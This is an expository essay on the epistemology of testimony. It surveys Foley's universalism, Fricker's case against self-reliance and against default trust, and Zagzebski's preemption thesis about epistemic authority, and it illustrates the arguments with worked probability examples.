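# When to rely on others' word and when to think for yourself: Foley, Fricker, Zagzebski and their critics

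## Whether to rely on other people at all

People learn most of what they know from others. They learn their date of birth, the shape of the continents and the causes of lung cancer from parents, teachers, doctors and books, and they check very little of it. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and the reasons for belief, call this source testimony, which means being told, in speech or writing, that something is so. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge, belief and the reasons for belief.

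In 2017 nearly thirty scholars at Princeton, Harvard and Yale signed an open letter urging new students to think for themselves and warning them about public opinion and echo chambers. Matheson and Lougheed begin the *Introduction* to their collection *Epistemic Autonomy* (2021) with that letter, and note that many introductory philosophy textbooks share its aim. They grant that the advice is good in some sense, but it is hard to say which. On nearly any question a student can find someone with more evidence or better training, and if she wants the truth, it seems she should just ask that person.

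Much of the debate centers on the work of three philosophers: Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001); Elizabeth Fricker, in "Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy", in Jennifer Lackey and Ernest Sosa's collection *The Epistemology of Testimony* (2006); and Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). (Elizabeth Fricker is not Miranda Fricker, who wrote *Epistemic Injustice*.) All three hold that a rational human being would take other people's word for at least some things. They disagree about why, and about how much we lose by giving up the idea of relying only on ourselves.

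### Two things called autonomy

Fricker's autonomous knower "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what she has found out with her own faculties. Zagzebski (2007), in *Ethical and epistemic egoism and the ideal of autonomy*, used the phrase "epistemically autonomous" in the same way, for a person who demands proof she can check herself and never believes anything on testimony. This is self-reliance, and it is much stricter than caution. A self-reliant patient will not accept a diagnosis on her doctor's word, even if she has excellent evidence that the doctor is honest and competent, because she wants the evidence for the diagnosis itself. Self-reliance does allow some kinds of help. In an example Matheson and Lougheed borrow from Allan Hazlett, a spectator has to stand on a friend's shoulders to see the play, but he still sees for himself whether Robinson has stolen second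 base.

Other authors ask for much less. Thomas Scanlon, in a 1972 article on freedom of expression, allowed an autonomous person to rely on others' judgment as long as she can give independent reasons to think it likely to be correct and weighs it against contrary evidence. In 2013, Zagzebski defined intellectual autonomy as "the right or ideal of self-direction in the acquisition or maintenance of beliefs" and distinguished it from epistemic autonomy. Autonomy in this weaker sense is self-governance, which means directing and answering for your own beliefs and may include deciding to trust someone. A patient who asks around, settles on a good surgeon and then believes what the surgeon tells her is self-governing without being self-reliant. Zagzebski goes on to argue that self-governance requires accepting some people as authorities.

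Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, thinks that philosophers should stop using the word "autonomy" for intellectual independence. Nathan King, whom Matheson and Lougheed quote, similarly says that autonomy means "thinking for ourselves, not by ourselves". Whichever idea gets the name, self-governance and independence need to be kept apart, because arguments for one are easily mistaken for arguments for the other. For example, the fact that nobody should let a demagogue control her thinking supports self-governance, but it gives her no reason to doubt her surgeon.

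Self-reliance has been attractive partly because some philosophers regard people who live on others' testimony as free riders on other people's intellectual work. Others think second-hand beliefs lack something that beliefs have when you have weighed them yourself. The ideal also appears to have a distinguished history. Matheson and Lougheed trace it to Descartes, who in 1628 forbade inquiring minds to rely on the ideas of others; to Locke, who held in 1689 that other people's opinions do not give us knowledge even when they are true; and to Kant. In his essay on enlightenment, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Kant called on readers to use their own understanding "without direction from another".

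In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, a reply to commentators on her 2012 book, Zagzebski (2014) maintains that nobody can use the work of Plato, Descartes, Locke or Kant to defend self-reliance. Two of those commentators support her in part, John Cottingham on Descartes and Kant, and Damian Leszczynski on Descartes. Leszczynski reads Descartes as defending trust in one's own faculties on the ground that God is certainly no deceiver. Trusting your own faculties is compatible with trusting other people's.

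Locke's remark also proves less than it seems to, because he denies that testimony yields knowledge, which leaves room for reasonable belief on testimony. Zagzebski uses "Lockean" for the view that religious faith is belief on the evidence of an expert's testimony. Kant's slogan fits self-governance at least as well as self-reliance. Descartes's rule is the hardest of the three to explain away, but it governs people conducting an inquiry and need not apply to someone asking the way to the station.

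The long history of the ideal of self-reliance does not justify it. Zagzebski finds the arguments for self-reliance weak, and in her 2007 paper she had already gone further, calling epistemic autonomy, as people commonly understand it, incoherent. Cottingham (2014), in *Authority and Trust*, takes her book to show that self-reliance is "a confused and probably incoherent ideal". Fricker is milder, and thinks the ideal is coherent but not an ideal for human beings.

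### Fricker's case against self-reliance

Fricker starts by pointing out that a self-reliant person would have to give up nearly all her knowledge of history, of the geography of places she has not visited, of science, and of who her parents are. Such a person also could not easily keep what she thinks she has observed herself. For example, someone who reads a blood pressure off a gauge relies on what others have told her about gauges and about blood.

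John Hardwig had made the same point in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which lists things he believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these, but not for all of them. For some beliefs, he doubts he could do even that. He never mastered freshman calculus, so he may never be able to follow the case for relativity, however long he works at it.

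The size of the loss does not settle the matter, since a determined individualist could reply that she would rather know little and know it well. Fricker tries to answer this reply by examining what we commit ourselves to when we accept that another person knows something. Suppose you accept that your neighbour knows the last train has gone. Because nobody can know something false, you are then committed to the train's having gone. If you still withhold belief until you have walked to the station, you are treating the same question as both settled and open. The argument requires only that you sometimes have good grounds for thinking that a speaker is sincere and knows what she is talking about, and Fricker gives a carefully stated rule for when you do. It requires no premise about the value of trust or community.

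Hardwig reaches a similar conclusion from a weaker premise. He holds that a layman has good reasons to believe a claim if he has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. Since people can have good reasons to believe something false, the layman is not committed to the claim's truth in quite the way that Fricker's listener is. But Hardwig's premise covers more cases, because one can often tell that a person has inquired properly without being able to tell that she has gained knowledge. Hardwig argues that it would be paradoxical to deny that such beliefs are rational, because then the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would become. He calls self-reliance a "romantic ideal", and says that if he pursued it on every question, his beliefs would be "uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational".

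Fricker then asks what a person would have to be like never to take anyone's word. Such a person might think that everyone around her is lying or deluded, in which case she is paranoid. She might be unable to work out what other people have seen, what they know and what they are trying to do, in which case she lacks a capacity that ordinary people use constantly. Or she might recognise that her neighbour knows about the train and is speaking sincerely, yet still not believe it, in which case her beliefs are incoherent.

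The conclusion applies only to someone who *never* trusts others, not to someone who distrusts a particular salesman or double-checks a surprising claim. A sceptic might try to avoid this conclusion in a way that the three descriptions do not obviously cover. She might say that she accuses nobody of lying and understands other people well enough, but never has sufficient evidence that any of them knows anything. She would then have to explain why she needs evidence before trusting her neighbour's eyesight but not before trusting her own.

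All of this depends on human limits, as Fricker says explicitly. She imagines a superior being with the time, senses and intellect to find out everything she wants to know for herself. Such a being could live by the ideal of self-reliance without knowing any less. Fricker thinks that if this being knew at first hand what a well-informed human knows largely through others, she would be better placed than the human, because her knowledge would be more secure and she would depend less on anybody else. One may regret not being such a creature, much as one may regret being unable to fly. Here Fricker does disagree with Zagzebski, who holds that self-reliance is incoherent, which would leave nothing to regret.

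### What second-hand knowledge costs

The regret rests on a principle about chains of testimony. Telling passes knowledge along, so if someone knows something because she trusted the person who told her, somebody must know it, or have known it, in another way, such as by seeing it or working it out. Hardwig similarly says that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with a person who has the evidence.

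Hardwig's best-known example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and five groups then sifted 300,000 interesting events to find the 47 that counted. Hardwig reports that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was reached. This does not refute Fricker's principle, because whoever combined the groups' results knows the total by inference rather than testimony, and each figure she used goes back to people who made the measurements. But no single person at the end of the chain of testimony has all the evidence for the result. Hardwig leaves readers to conclude either that a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it or that the knower is the team.

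The first problem with believing a claim passed along a chain of people is that any of them may make a mistake or lie. If a claim passes through five people, each of whom independently has a 95% chance of passing it on correctly, the chance that it arrives intact is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten people, it is about 60%. The last listener can therefore have rather weak grounds for believing the claim even when everyone in the chain is reliable.

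Real transmission is usually better than this, because it seldom runs along a single line. Zagzebski discusses the problem for religious traditions that hand down an original revelation. On a simple chain model, nobody is as justified as the first witness, and belief weakens with distance. She accepts John Schwenkler's reply that actual traditions have several chains, with back-tracking, double-checking and supervision of the whole process. Agreement between independent chains is strong evidence. To continue the invented example, suppose that two separate five-person chains each carry a single digit, and that a chain which fails delivers one of the nine wrong digits at random. If the two digits agree, the chance that they are right is about 99%. This holds only if the chains are separate, since two chains that begin with the same careless copyist will agree on his mistake.

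Fricker also says that relying on others involves a loss of practical independence. Hardwig may be right to believe what his mechanic says about the carburettor, but that belief does not enable him to rebuild one or to work out why the car stalls next time. He has to go back to the mechanic, who may no longer be in business or honest.

The remaining, less obvious drawback is that someone who has only a conclusion may not recognise a defeater, meaning information that cancels her reason for the belief. A person who has the evidence generally knows what would count against the belief. Suppose a doctor relies on one large trial to tell a patient that a drug is safe, and a newspaper later reports that the laboratory behind the trial had mixed up its samples. The doctor sees at once that the advice no longer stands. The patient, who has never heard of the trial, can read the same report and keep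 taking the drug. The doctor could telephone to tell her of the problem, but she depends on the doctor for that too.

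## Whose word to accept: trust by default or trust on evidence

A patient can find out where her doctor trained, but people also accept a great deal from speakers they know nothing about, such as a man on a station platform who says the connecting train leaves from the other side. Foley holds that a stranger's opinion deserves some credit by default, though particular facts about him can take it away. Fricker, by contrast, thinks a listener should not believe a speaker until she has evidence that he is reliable on the subject.

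Foley distinguishes three policies on taking other people's word. Egotists take nobody's word for anything, which is the self-reliance of the previous section. Egoists take a person's word only when they have evidence that she is reliable on the matter in question. Universalists treat anybody's opinion as a prima facie reason, one that counts unless something defeats it, even if they know nothing else about the person. Foley is a universalist. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, adopts his terms but rejects universalism. She is an egoist by his definition, although her position does not involve the conceit that the word suggests.

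The terms vary between texts. Foley's 2005 article, *Universal Intellectual Trust*, uses "egoism" for what his book calls "egotism". Zagzebski calls someone who trusts nobody an "extreme" egoist and someone who asks for evidence before trusting others a "standard" egoist.

### Foley's argument from self-trust

Foley tries to show that people who trust themselves are under pressure to trust others too. In outline:

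1. Nobody can show that her own faculties are reliable without using those same faculties.
2. It is reasonable for her to trust them anyway.
3. Other people have shaped most of her beliefs, and her faculties are much like theirs.
4. So if she trusts herself but gives other people's opinions no initial credit, she risks inconsistency.

The first step is the problem of circularity. You can test your memory against a diary, but then you rely on your eyes to read the diary and on your memory that you wrote it. Descartes had the same problem when he used careful reasoning to prove that a good God exists, and then used God's goodness to justify trusting careful reasoning. Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, thinks that more recent attempts do no better. Some philosophers accuse the sceptic of incoherence because she has to use reason to attack reason. Foley answers that she can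 assume for the sake of argument that our faculties are reliable, and then try to show that careful use of them turns up evidence against them. Others, such as Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson, argue from the nature of reference or belief that we could not be wrong about nearly everything. But anyone who accepts their intricate arguments is trusting the very faculties in question.

Foley (2001, Conclusion) argues that all inquiry requires a leap of intellectual faith in oneself, but that it can still be rational. His standard for rationality is whether a person's beliefs would stand up to her own criticism, given that she wants them to be accurate and comprehensive. If she has examined how she forms beliefs and found nothing she would correct, she has done what she can. Foley accepts that a brain in a vat might meet this standard equally well and still be wrong about almost everything.

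Fricker agrees with most of this, but thinks Foley says too little about why a person may use her faculties before she has examined them. She suggests that a person may do so because nobody can form beliefs without using their faculties, and nobody can have a duty to avoid the unavoidable. She later uses this modest defence of self-trust to argue against universalism.

The third step brings in other people. We adopt many beliefs from parents, siblings and teachers without much thought, then use them to form and judge new ones. If those people were generally unreliable, much of what we now believe would be suspect. Foley also points out that people across times and cultures have broadly similar intellectual equipment. Someone who trusts her own eyes, memory and reasoning needs to explain why she gives no credit to another person's.

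The 2005 article illustrates the conclusion with a person called Anonymous. You have a list of Anonymous's beliefs, but you do not know who Anonymous is. Suppose the list includes a claim on which you have no opinion and no other evidence. An egoist ignores the entry, because she has no evidence that Anonymous is reliable on that subject. Foley thinks the entry gives you some reason to believe the claim, because for all you know Anonymous is an ordinary human being with an ordinary upbringing, which is enough for his argument.

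A list of beliefs also leaves out the possibility of lying. In ordinary life we mostly learn what people believe from what they tell us. Gelfert (2005), reviewing Foley's book in *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy*, points out that a reader who accepts Foley's whole argument about opinions can still wonder whether to believe what people say. Fricker adds that people seldom tell each other what is obvious, so the beliefs they pass on are more surprising than their other beliefs and more likely to be wrong. But speakers may take more care over what they assert than over what they privately believe, since others will hold them responsible for it.

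Foley calls his conclusion contingent because the third step of his argument relies on facts about human life that could have been different. Someone stranded among creatures with quite different senses and histories could trust herself and distrust them without inconsistency. Foley therefore differs from philosophers who think testimony is necessarily credible. Gelfert mentions Tony Coady, who argues that a public language could not exist unless testimony were generally reliable, and Tyler Burge, who takes the fact that a statement is intelligible as a sign that it comes from a rational source. Foley would say only that, as things are, it is very hard to trust yourself and give other people no credit without being inconsistent.

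### When you already have an opinion

Strong evidence against a stranger's claim defeats the credit Foley gives it, as does evidence that the stranger is often wrong about such things. The listener's own contrary opinion also defeats it, so Foley's universalism requires much less trust than it first seems to.

Gelfert sets out Foley's position as three theses. According to the credibility thesis, I risk inconsistency if I trust my own current opinions but do not generally trust the opinions of others. According to the priority thesis, if my opinion conflicts with yours, the conflict defeats the reason your opinion would have given me. Under the special reasons thesis, however, I may still have to defer to you if I have reason to think you are better placed than I am to judge the question. Foley applies the same scheme to conflicts with one's own past opinions.

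Suppose you believe a museum is closed on Mondays, and a stranger believes it is open. On Foley's view, you may keep your belief unless you have a special reason to give it up, such as learning that the stranger sells tickets there. You don't know who Anonymous is, so Anonymous can never give you a special reason of this kind, and you may keep your beliefs when entries on the list contradict them.

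The priority thesis is harder to defend than the credibility thesis. If a stranger's faculties and upbringing are enough like yours to make the stranger credible when you have no opinion, it is not obvious why the stranger has no credibility when you do have one. Foley can reply that the stranger's credibility came from your trust in yourself, and that you can hardly use that trust as a reason to abandon an opinion it supports. This explains why you need not defer to the stranger, but it less clearly explains why you should remain as confident as you were before.

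### Fricker's rule

Fricker's 2006 paper on testimony and autonomy sets five conditions for accepting someone's word. The speaker must be sincere, well enough placed on the question that any belief she formed about it would almost certainly be knowledge, and better placed than the listener. The listener must recognise all of this and not be aware of significant testimony to the contrary.

A universalist would drop the fourth condition. The man on the platform may be sincere and know the station well, but on Fricker's rule you should believe him only if you have grounds for thinking so. Often you will have some, because he is wearing a railway uniform, say, or carrying a commuter's bag. In her 2014 paper Fricker gives the example of people who have lived in Australia, whom she expects to know about its weather, landscape and roads. She also rejects the idea that trust stops being trust once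 you have evidence for it. You may have ample evidence of an old friend's virtues, and it would be both insulting and confused to say that you therefore do not trust her.

Fricker distinguishes two degrees of deference, which is believing something because another person believes or says it. Suppose, to adapt her concert examples, that a cellist plays an encore and his sister, who is sitting next to you, says that it is by Fauré. If you had no firm view and you believe her, your deference is weak. If you were sure that it was by Saint-Saëns but give up that belief because she has heard him practise the piece for weeks, your deference is strong.

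Fricker (2014) says that weak deference is right when you have evidence that the speaker is expert on the topic, and strong deference when you have evidence that she is more expert than you. She thinks deference is then mandatory. If you recognise that the sister knows who wrote the piece but go on believing it was Saint-Saëns, your beliefs are incoherent, as in the case of the neighbour and the last train.

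Fricker's condition for strong deference is very close to Foley's special reasons thesis. Both philosophers say that when two people disagree, one should yield to the other if she has reason to think the other is better placed to judge. They therefore disagree mainly about weak deference, where the listener has no view of her own and knows nothing in particular about the speaker.

### Fricker's case against Foley

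Fricker finds two arguments in Foley's talk of inconsistency. One starts from a person's belief in her own reliability. If certain features explain why she is reliable, then anyone else with those features is very probably reliable too. Fricker accepts this principle, and says that what follows from it depends on which features those are and who has them.

She argues that similar faculties give us little reason to trust other people. They make people reliable about everyday matters, such as the obvious properties of things in front of them, but we rarely need to ask about those. We want to know things like what happened at an important meeting or which laptop is the best value on a small budget, and people's reliability about these depends on how careful they are, what they have studied and where they have been. A shared upbringing gives slightly more support. If my school taught science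 well, I have some reason to trust another former pupil about chemistry, but that reason doesn't extend to people in general.

She adds that the comparison with oneself is usually unnecessary. I can know that my doctor went to an excellent medical school even if I have no skill in diagnosis myself, so I am not reasoning from my reliability to hers.

Gelfert also doubts that people in modern Western societies are similar enough for Foley's argument. But he observes that testimony works remarkably well between different cultural groups, which is awkward for Fricker as well as for Foley. If trust rested only on a shared background, we would expect strangers' word to be far less useful than it is. Fricker would presumably answer that we know more about strangers than we notice, and that our evidence about their jobs, habits and circumstances justifies our trust. This is plausible for the man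 in the railway uniform, but less so for Anonymous.

The force of Fricker's attack depends largely on how strong universalism is. She takes it to be the view that another person's belief, if nothing defeats it, is enough to justify full belief, and that we can gain knowledge this way. She admits that some of Foley's statements fit a weaker view, on which the other person's belief is only some evidence. Her point about dull matters does much less damage to that view.

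Suppose you think it 50% likely that the museum opens on Mondays, and people in the town are right about such things 60% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. If you learn that one of them thinks it opens, you should raise your estimate to 60%. That is too low for belief, though it might justify a short walk to the museum. If five of them think so, and they formed their opinions independently, your estimate should be about 88%. Weak reasons can add up to a strong one even when nobody involved is an expert. A stranger's opinion would give you no reason at all only if people did no better than guess, as may happen on some specialised questions.

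The weaker view does not explain how you can simply believe the man on the platform, as most of us do. It also fits the argument from self-trust rather badly. I believe what I remember unless something is wrong, rather than treating my memory as slight evidence to be added to other evidence. If consistency requires me to treat others as I treat myself, it should require me to believe them too. So the argument, if it works, seems to prove the strong conclusion that Fricker attacks. And a universalist who retreats to the figure of 60% is relying on evidence about how often people are right, which Fricker has no reason to reject.

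Fricker reports that Foley himself says universalism and egoism differ in degree, in how much evidence about a person one needs. She finds this puzzling, since one either presumes that people are trustworthy or waits for evidence that they are. But on the weaker view, his remark seems about right.

### Treating like cases alike

The other argument that Fricker finds in Foley is that if I rely on my own faculties, and other people's are relevantly similar, I ought to rely on theirs. This argument does not require me to believe that I am reliable. Fricker takes Zagzebski's version of the argument from self-trust to be of this kind.

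Zagzebski's version relies on conscientiousness, by which she means using one's faculties as well as one can to reach the truth. A conscientious person will find that other normal adults share her natural desire for truth and her general powers. If she trusts herself and treats like cases alike, she is committed to trusting them. Another person's belief therefore always gives her a prima facie reason to share it, and a stronger one if that person formed it conscientiously. In *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, Zagzebski (2013) concludes that epistemic egoism is no more defensible than ethical egoism.

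Fricker would not find the comparison damaging. An egotist, like an ethical egoist, can accept the rule that like cases should be treated alike and still insist that nobody else is like her. What we know about human beings may make that claim preposterous, but it is consistent with the rule.

She also denies that the rule binds us here. If you are running from a predator and the only way across a ravine is a rotten-looking bridge, you have to rely on it without any evidence that it will hold. You can later refuse to cross other rotten-looking bridges when you have no pressing reason to, without being inconsistent. Fricker thinks that we similarly rely on our own faculties because we have no alternative, but we can usually do without a particular stranger's opinion.

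The bridge example works against Zagzebski only if self-trust is a last resort, and she gives it a more positive role. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) considers a father who hears from many sources he has always found trustworthy that his son is dead. She asks what makes these reports reasons for him to believe it. She answers that a reason just is whatever a conscientiously self-reflective person would take as a sign of the truth. On this account, self-trust comes before reasons, since without it we would have none. If that is right, self-trust is not a last resort. But she still has to show that the trust I need to have any reasons extends to people whose faculties I can do without, and the similarity between us does not seem enough to show it.

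Fricker suspects that the rule appeals to us because of a moral idea. I can accept chocolate one day and refuse it the next for no reason, but a teacher who punishes one child for stealing and lets off the others does wrong, because she owes them equal treatment. Perhaps we think we owe other people a similar respect as thinkers, and should presume them reliable until we learn otherwise. Fricker considers this the best case for universalism but rejects it. It would be respectful to believe you, but that doesn't make what you say any more likely to be true. I can show you respect by listening carefully and being ready to think again.

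Charity Anderson (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Conscientious Belief*, agrees with Fricker about the range of the argument. We may all be similarly able to tell the time or see that it is raining, but on less mundane questions people differ in aptitude and training. She notes that Zagzebski's prima facie reason is weak, since it need not be enough for belief and other considerations may easily defeat it. Anderson finds the principle plausible because this reason is weak, and doubts that the principle counts for much against the egoist.

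She also sees a dilemma about conscientiousness. If being conscientious is easy, nearly everyone manages it, and following the advice to trust conscientious people means carrying on as we are. If it is demanding, most people are not conscientious most of the time, and we seldom have evidence that a given person is. A student may not even know whether he did his best in an exam until he sees his marks.

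Zagzebski replies that she takes no position on how often a universalist would believe someone whom an egoist would not. Even when they reach the same beliefs, she thinks there is "a world of difference" between treating others as innocent until proven guilty and asking them to prove their innocence. The first attitude makes us humbler and helps correct our tendency to overrate ourselves.

Fricker would object that humility is not evidence. The objection is only partly fair, because people who overrate themselves make mistakes, and a habit of crediting others may well lead them to more true beliefs. But this case for the habit depends on how people actually behave. An egoist who knew that she tended to undervalue other people's opinions could correct for it without becoming a universalist. Zagzebski's reply is therefore better support for adopting an attitude than for the claim that consistency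 requires it.

### Does self-trust come first?

All these arguments start with a person who trusts herself and move to what she owes others. Patrick Rysiew doubts that self-trust comes first. Children believe their parents long before they have any view about their own reliability. Foley rests self-trust on self-criticism, but Gelfert remarks that self-criticism seems to be modelled on debate with other people. If trust in others is as basic as trust in oneself, Foley does not need to derive one from the other, and Fricker cannot assume that only trust in others needs evidence.

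Fricker replies that she is asking what justifies our beliefs, not how we came to hold them. She adds that the self-trust in question is simply reliance on perception, memory and elementary reasoning, which depends much less on others than a person's picture of herself does. She cites Paul Harris's account of experiments in which quite young children reject what an authoritative adult tells them when it conflicts with what they have seen. The experiments show that children's trust in adults has limits, but not that children trust adults only on evidence.

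The history of a person's beliefs also matters to Fricker's own policy. I trust my doctor because she went to a good medical school, but I know that the school is good, and even that it exists, because people told me. Gelfert's general version of the problem is that if I use only what I have observed myself, I have too little evidence to say how reliable people are, and if I add what others have observed, I am relying on testimony to support testimony. Fricker concedes that, because everyone begins with a period of uncritical trust, our evidence for other people's reliability can only be local. We can check a particular speaker against the rest of what we believe, but not everything we have learned from others at once.

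Fricker's rule still stands as advice to an adult deciding whether to believe a particular person. It is better advice than Foley's whenever a mistake would have serious consequences and evidence about the speaker is easy to get. But the adult who follows it relies on many beliefs that she first accepted on trust, and Foley better explains why she may keep relying on them.

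## What to do with your own reasons once you have found an authority

Foley and Fricker agree that you should yield to someone you have reason to think is better placed to judge. That leaves open what to do with the reasons you already had. Suppose, in an example from Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, that you are hiking in the Alps and the botanist leading the tour says that the purple flowers in the meadow are Bavarian gentians. You have read a little about alpine flowers yourself. You could add her opinion to what you have read and see which way the total points. Zagzebski thinks that if the botanist is an authority for you, you should let her opinion take the place of your reading. (Dormandy's paper is one of several that share a title with Zagzebski's 2012 book.)

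### How Zagzebski adapts Raz

Zagzebski models her account on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority in *The Morality of Freedom*. According to Raz, you normally show that someone has authority over you by showing that you will comply better with the reasons that already apply to you if you follow her directives than if you try to follow those reasons directly. Her directives then replace your own weighing of those reasons. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) retells Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. He may know that he is late and that a ticket would be expensive, but he does not weigh these things against the law.

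Zagzebski's preemption thesis applies this to belief. If an authority believes something, that is a reason for me to believe it, and it replaces my other reasons on the question instead of joining them. I still have the other reasons, but I no longer use them. Baril explains in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book, that my reason is also content-independent, meaning that it does not depend on what the authority believes. If the botanist had said that the flowers were spring gentians, I would have had the same reason to believe that.

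Zagzebski offers two tests for whether someone counts as an authority for me. The first is whether I judge conscientiously that I am more likely to reach the truth and avoid falsehood by believing what that person believes than by working the question out myself. The second is whether I judge that a belief I take from that person is more likely to survive my own conscientious reflection than one I work out myself. She includes the second test because nobody can finally confirm that a belief is true. She thinks the best check we have is whether the belief holds up as we gain experience and revise our other beliefs.

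Both tests leave the judgement to the person who defers, which is how Zagzebski reconciles authority with autonomy. If a self-governing person finds on conscientious reflection that someone else is right more often about a subject, she would violate her own standard if she insisted on working it out alone. Zagzebski concludes that believing on authority follows from self-governance and is not merely compatible with it. This is a good answer to the charge that deference is always servile, but it shows only that a self-governing person would end up believing what the authority believes. Zagzebski needs a further argument to show that such a person should also set her own reasons aside.

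Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, thinks the first test is too easy to pass. In his example, Al knows that he is very likely to be wrong about some question, and that Sue, a student, is slightly less likely to be wrong but still usually is. Sue passes the test, but Al should not believe her. The best available option is good enough when you have to act, but you do not have to hold a belief. Zagzebski admits that the test is not sufficient in such cases. Keren would also require Al to have grounds for thinking that Sue has good reasons for her view. A legislature can give people a reason to drive on the left when they had none, but a botanist who has no good reason to think the flowers are gentians cannot give you a reason to believe it by saying so.

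Zagzebski also distinguishes two kinds of reasons. Third-person or theoretical reasons are what people usually call evidence, such as the shape of a leaf, and anyone can take them into account. First-person or deliberative reasons, such as my trust in the botanist, are reasons only for the person deciding what to believe. She holds that the two kinds do not add together. Lackey objects that no evidence could then count against a belief held on authority, and that it cannot be rational to hold a belief that nothing could defeat. Zagzebski does not want that result, since she allows that evidence can show that someone is not an authority. She also maintains that her tests give even someone who is only weighing evidence a reason to accept authorities, so it is fair to assess her argument in terms of evidence.

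### The track-record argument

Raz imagines that you have to decide whether to sell shares, and that all you know about a financial adviser is that she is right more often than you are. If you made up your own mind and then gave her view extra weight, you would still sometimes go against her, and in those cases you would make more mistakes than she does. Raz concludes that you can match her record only by letting her judgement replace yours, and Zagzebski applies the argument to belief.

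Raz is correct that sometimes overruling an authority, with no other information, makes your record worse. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the authority is right 90% of the time and you are right 70% of the time, and that your errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, you will both be right on 63 and both wrong on 3. She alone will be right on 27, and you alone on 7. When you disagree, then, she is right about 79% of the time. You will get 90 answers right if you always follow her, 70 if you always keep your own view, and about 80 if you toss a coin whenever you disagree.

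Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, which should make them right only about 63% of the time.

Lackey points out that you could do as well as the rats by keeping all your reasons and recognising that the authority's opinion always outweighs them. In the invented example, weighing the reasons correctly has this result, because the odds are nearly four to one in her favour whenever you disagree. The people watching the light did badly because they weighed their evidence badly. So the argument shows that you should always follow the authority if you know only how often each of you is right, but not that her opinion replaces your reasons.

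Usually you know more than that. Lackey suggests that you could improve on the authority's record by following her except when you know, or are certain, that she is wrong. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, answers that laypeople are seldom in a position to know this, and that they are often certain because they are ignorant. Overruling her improves on her record only if you are right more than half the time when you do it, and on the figures above you are right in only about 21% of your disagreements. Feeling certain is not enough reason to overrule her, but you may do much better than 21% if you saw someone plant the flowers and read the label on the pot.

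### When the authority agrees with you

When you and the authority agree in the example, your shared answer is right 63 times out of 66, or about 95% of the time. If you let her opinion replace your reasons, you can rely only on her 90% accuracy. You still believe the right thing, but with less confidence than you are entitled to.

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, observes that Zagzebski discusses belief as all or nothing, whereas people hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. For such beliefs, preemption requires you to adopt the authority's degree of confidence. If you are 97% sure, on good grounds, that the flowers are gentians, and the botanist is 90% sure, you would have to become less confident on learning that an expert agrees with you. Jäger had already raised the problem of shared beliefs in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), where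 he proposed that authorities should help us put our own reasons in their proper place.

Dormandy adds that Raz's own theory does not have this consequence. For Raz, an authority's command displaces only your reasons *against* doing what she commands. The law gives you sufficient reason not to kill people, but it is better if you also refrain because killing is wrong. Dormandy thinks supporting reasons are worth keeping for beliefs too, partly in case the authority proves unreliable. If the botanist got her credentials through plagiarism, a hiker who still relies on her own reading has some support left for her belief.

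Defenders of preemption reply that keeping your own reasons means counting them twice. If the botanist has read the same field guide as you, her opinion already takes it into account. To adapt the figures to this case, suppose she has already made full use of everything you know, so your opinion gives no further information about whether she is right. You could still be right 70% of the time if you agreed with her on 75% of the questions she got right and 75% of those she got wrong.

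| | Independent errors | She has already used your evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which you agree | 66 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Chance that the shared answer is right | 95% | 90% |
| Questions on which you disagree | 34 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Chance that she is right when you disagree | 79% | 90% |

In the case on the right, you lose nothing by replacing your reasons with her opinion. Many real cases fall in between. For instance, if you both learned botany from the same faulty book, you will sometimes agree because you are making the same mistake, so the chance that you are both right when you agree is less than 95%.

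Dormandy answers that there are many informed amateurs, who have done some research on subjects that non-experts can partly understand. If the flowers are gentians, an amateur should be able to find some sign of it herself, and finding one should make her more confident. This is plausible when she has looked at the flowers herself, but less so when she has only read a book that every botanist knows.

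Dormandy thinks you should base your belief on the authority's opinion together with any supporting reasons you have. She does not want you to preempt contrary reasons either, because she thinks they have no force once you learn the authority's opinion. You can assume that the authority has considered and rejected them. But this is hard to combine with her view of supporting reasons. In the independent case, agreement raises the chance that the authority is right from 90% to 95%, and disagreement lowers it to 79%. In the other case, neither makes any difference. A hiker who became 95% sure after every agreement and stayed 90% sure after every disagreement would be about 94% confident on average, but right only 90% of the time. Dormandy says that if your contrary reasons keep some force, the other person is less than a full authority, as a supervisor may be to an advanced doctoral student.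 If so, it is hard to see how your supporting reasons could add much to a full authority's opinion.

### Suspending judgement

Keren agrees with Zagzebski that we should often believe preemptively, but he rejects the track-record argument for it. Unlike an investor, who must either sell shares or keep them, a person deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement, and may prefer to do so when she and the authority disagree.

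We can give 1 point for believing a truth, 0 for suspending judgement, and a penalty of some number of points for believing a falsehood. If you follow the authority on all 34 disagreements in the original example, you gain 27 points and incur 7 penalties. You would do better to suspend judgement on those questions if the penalty is more than about 3.9 points. Someone deciding whether a mushroom is edible may well think a false belief is that bad. Dormandy notes that the gap between you and the authority matters too. If the authority is right 70% of the time and you are right 60% of the time, suspending judgement becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds about 1.6 points.

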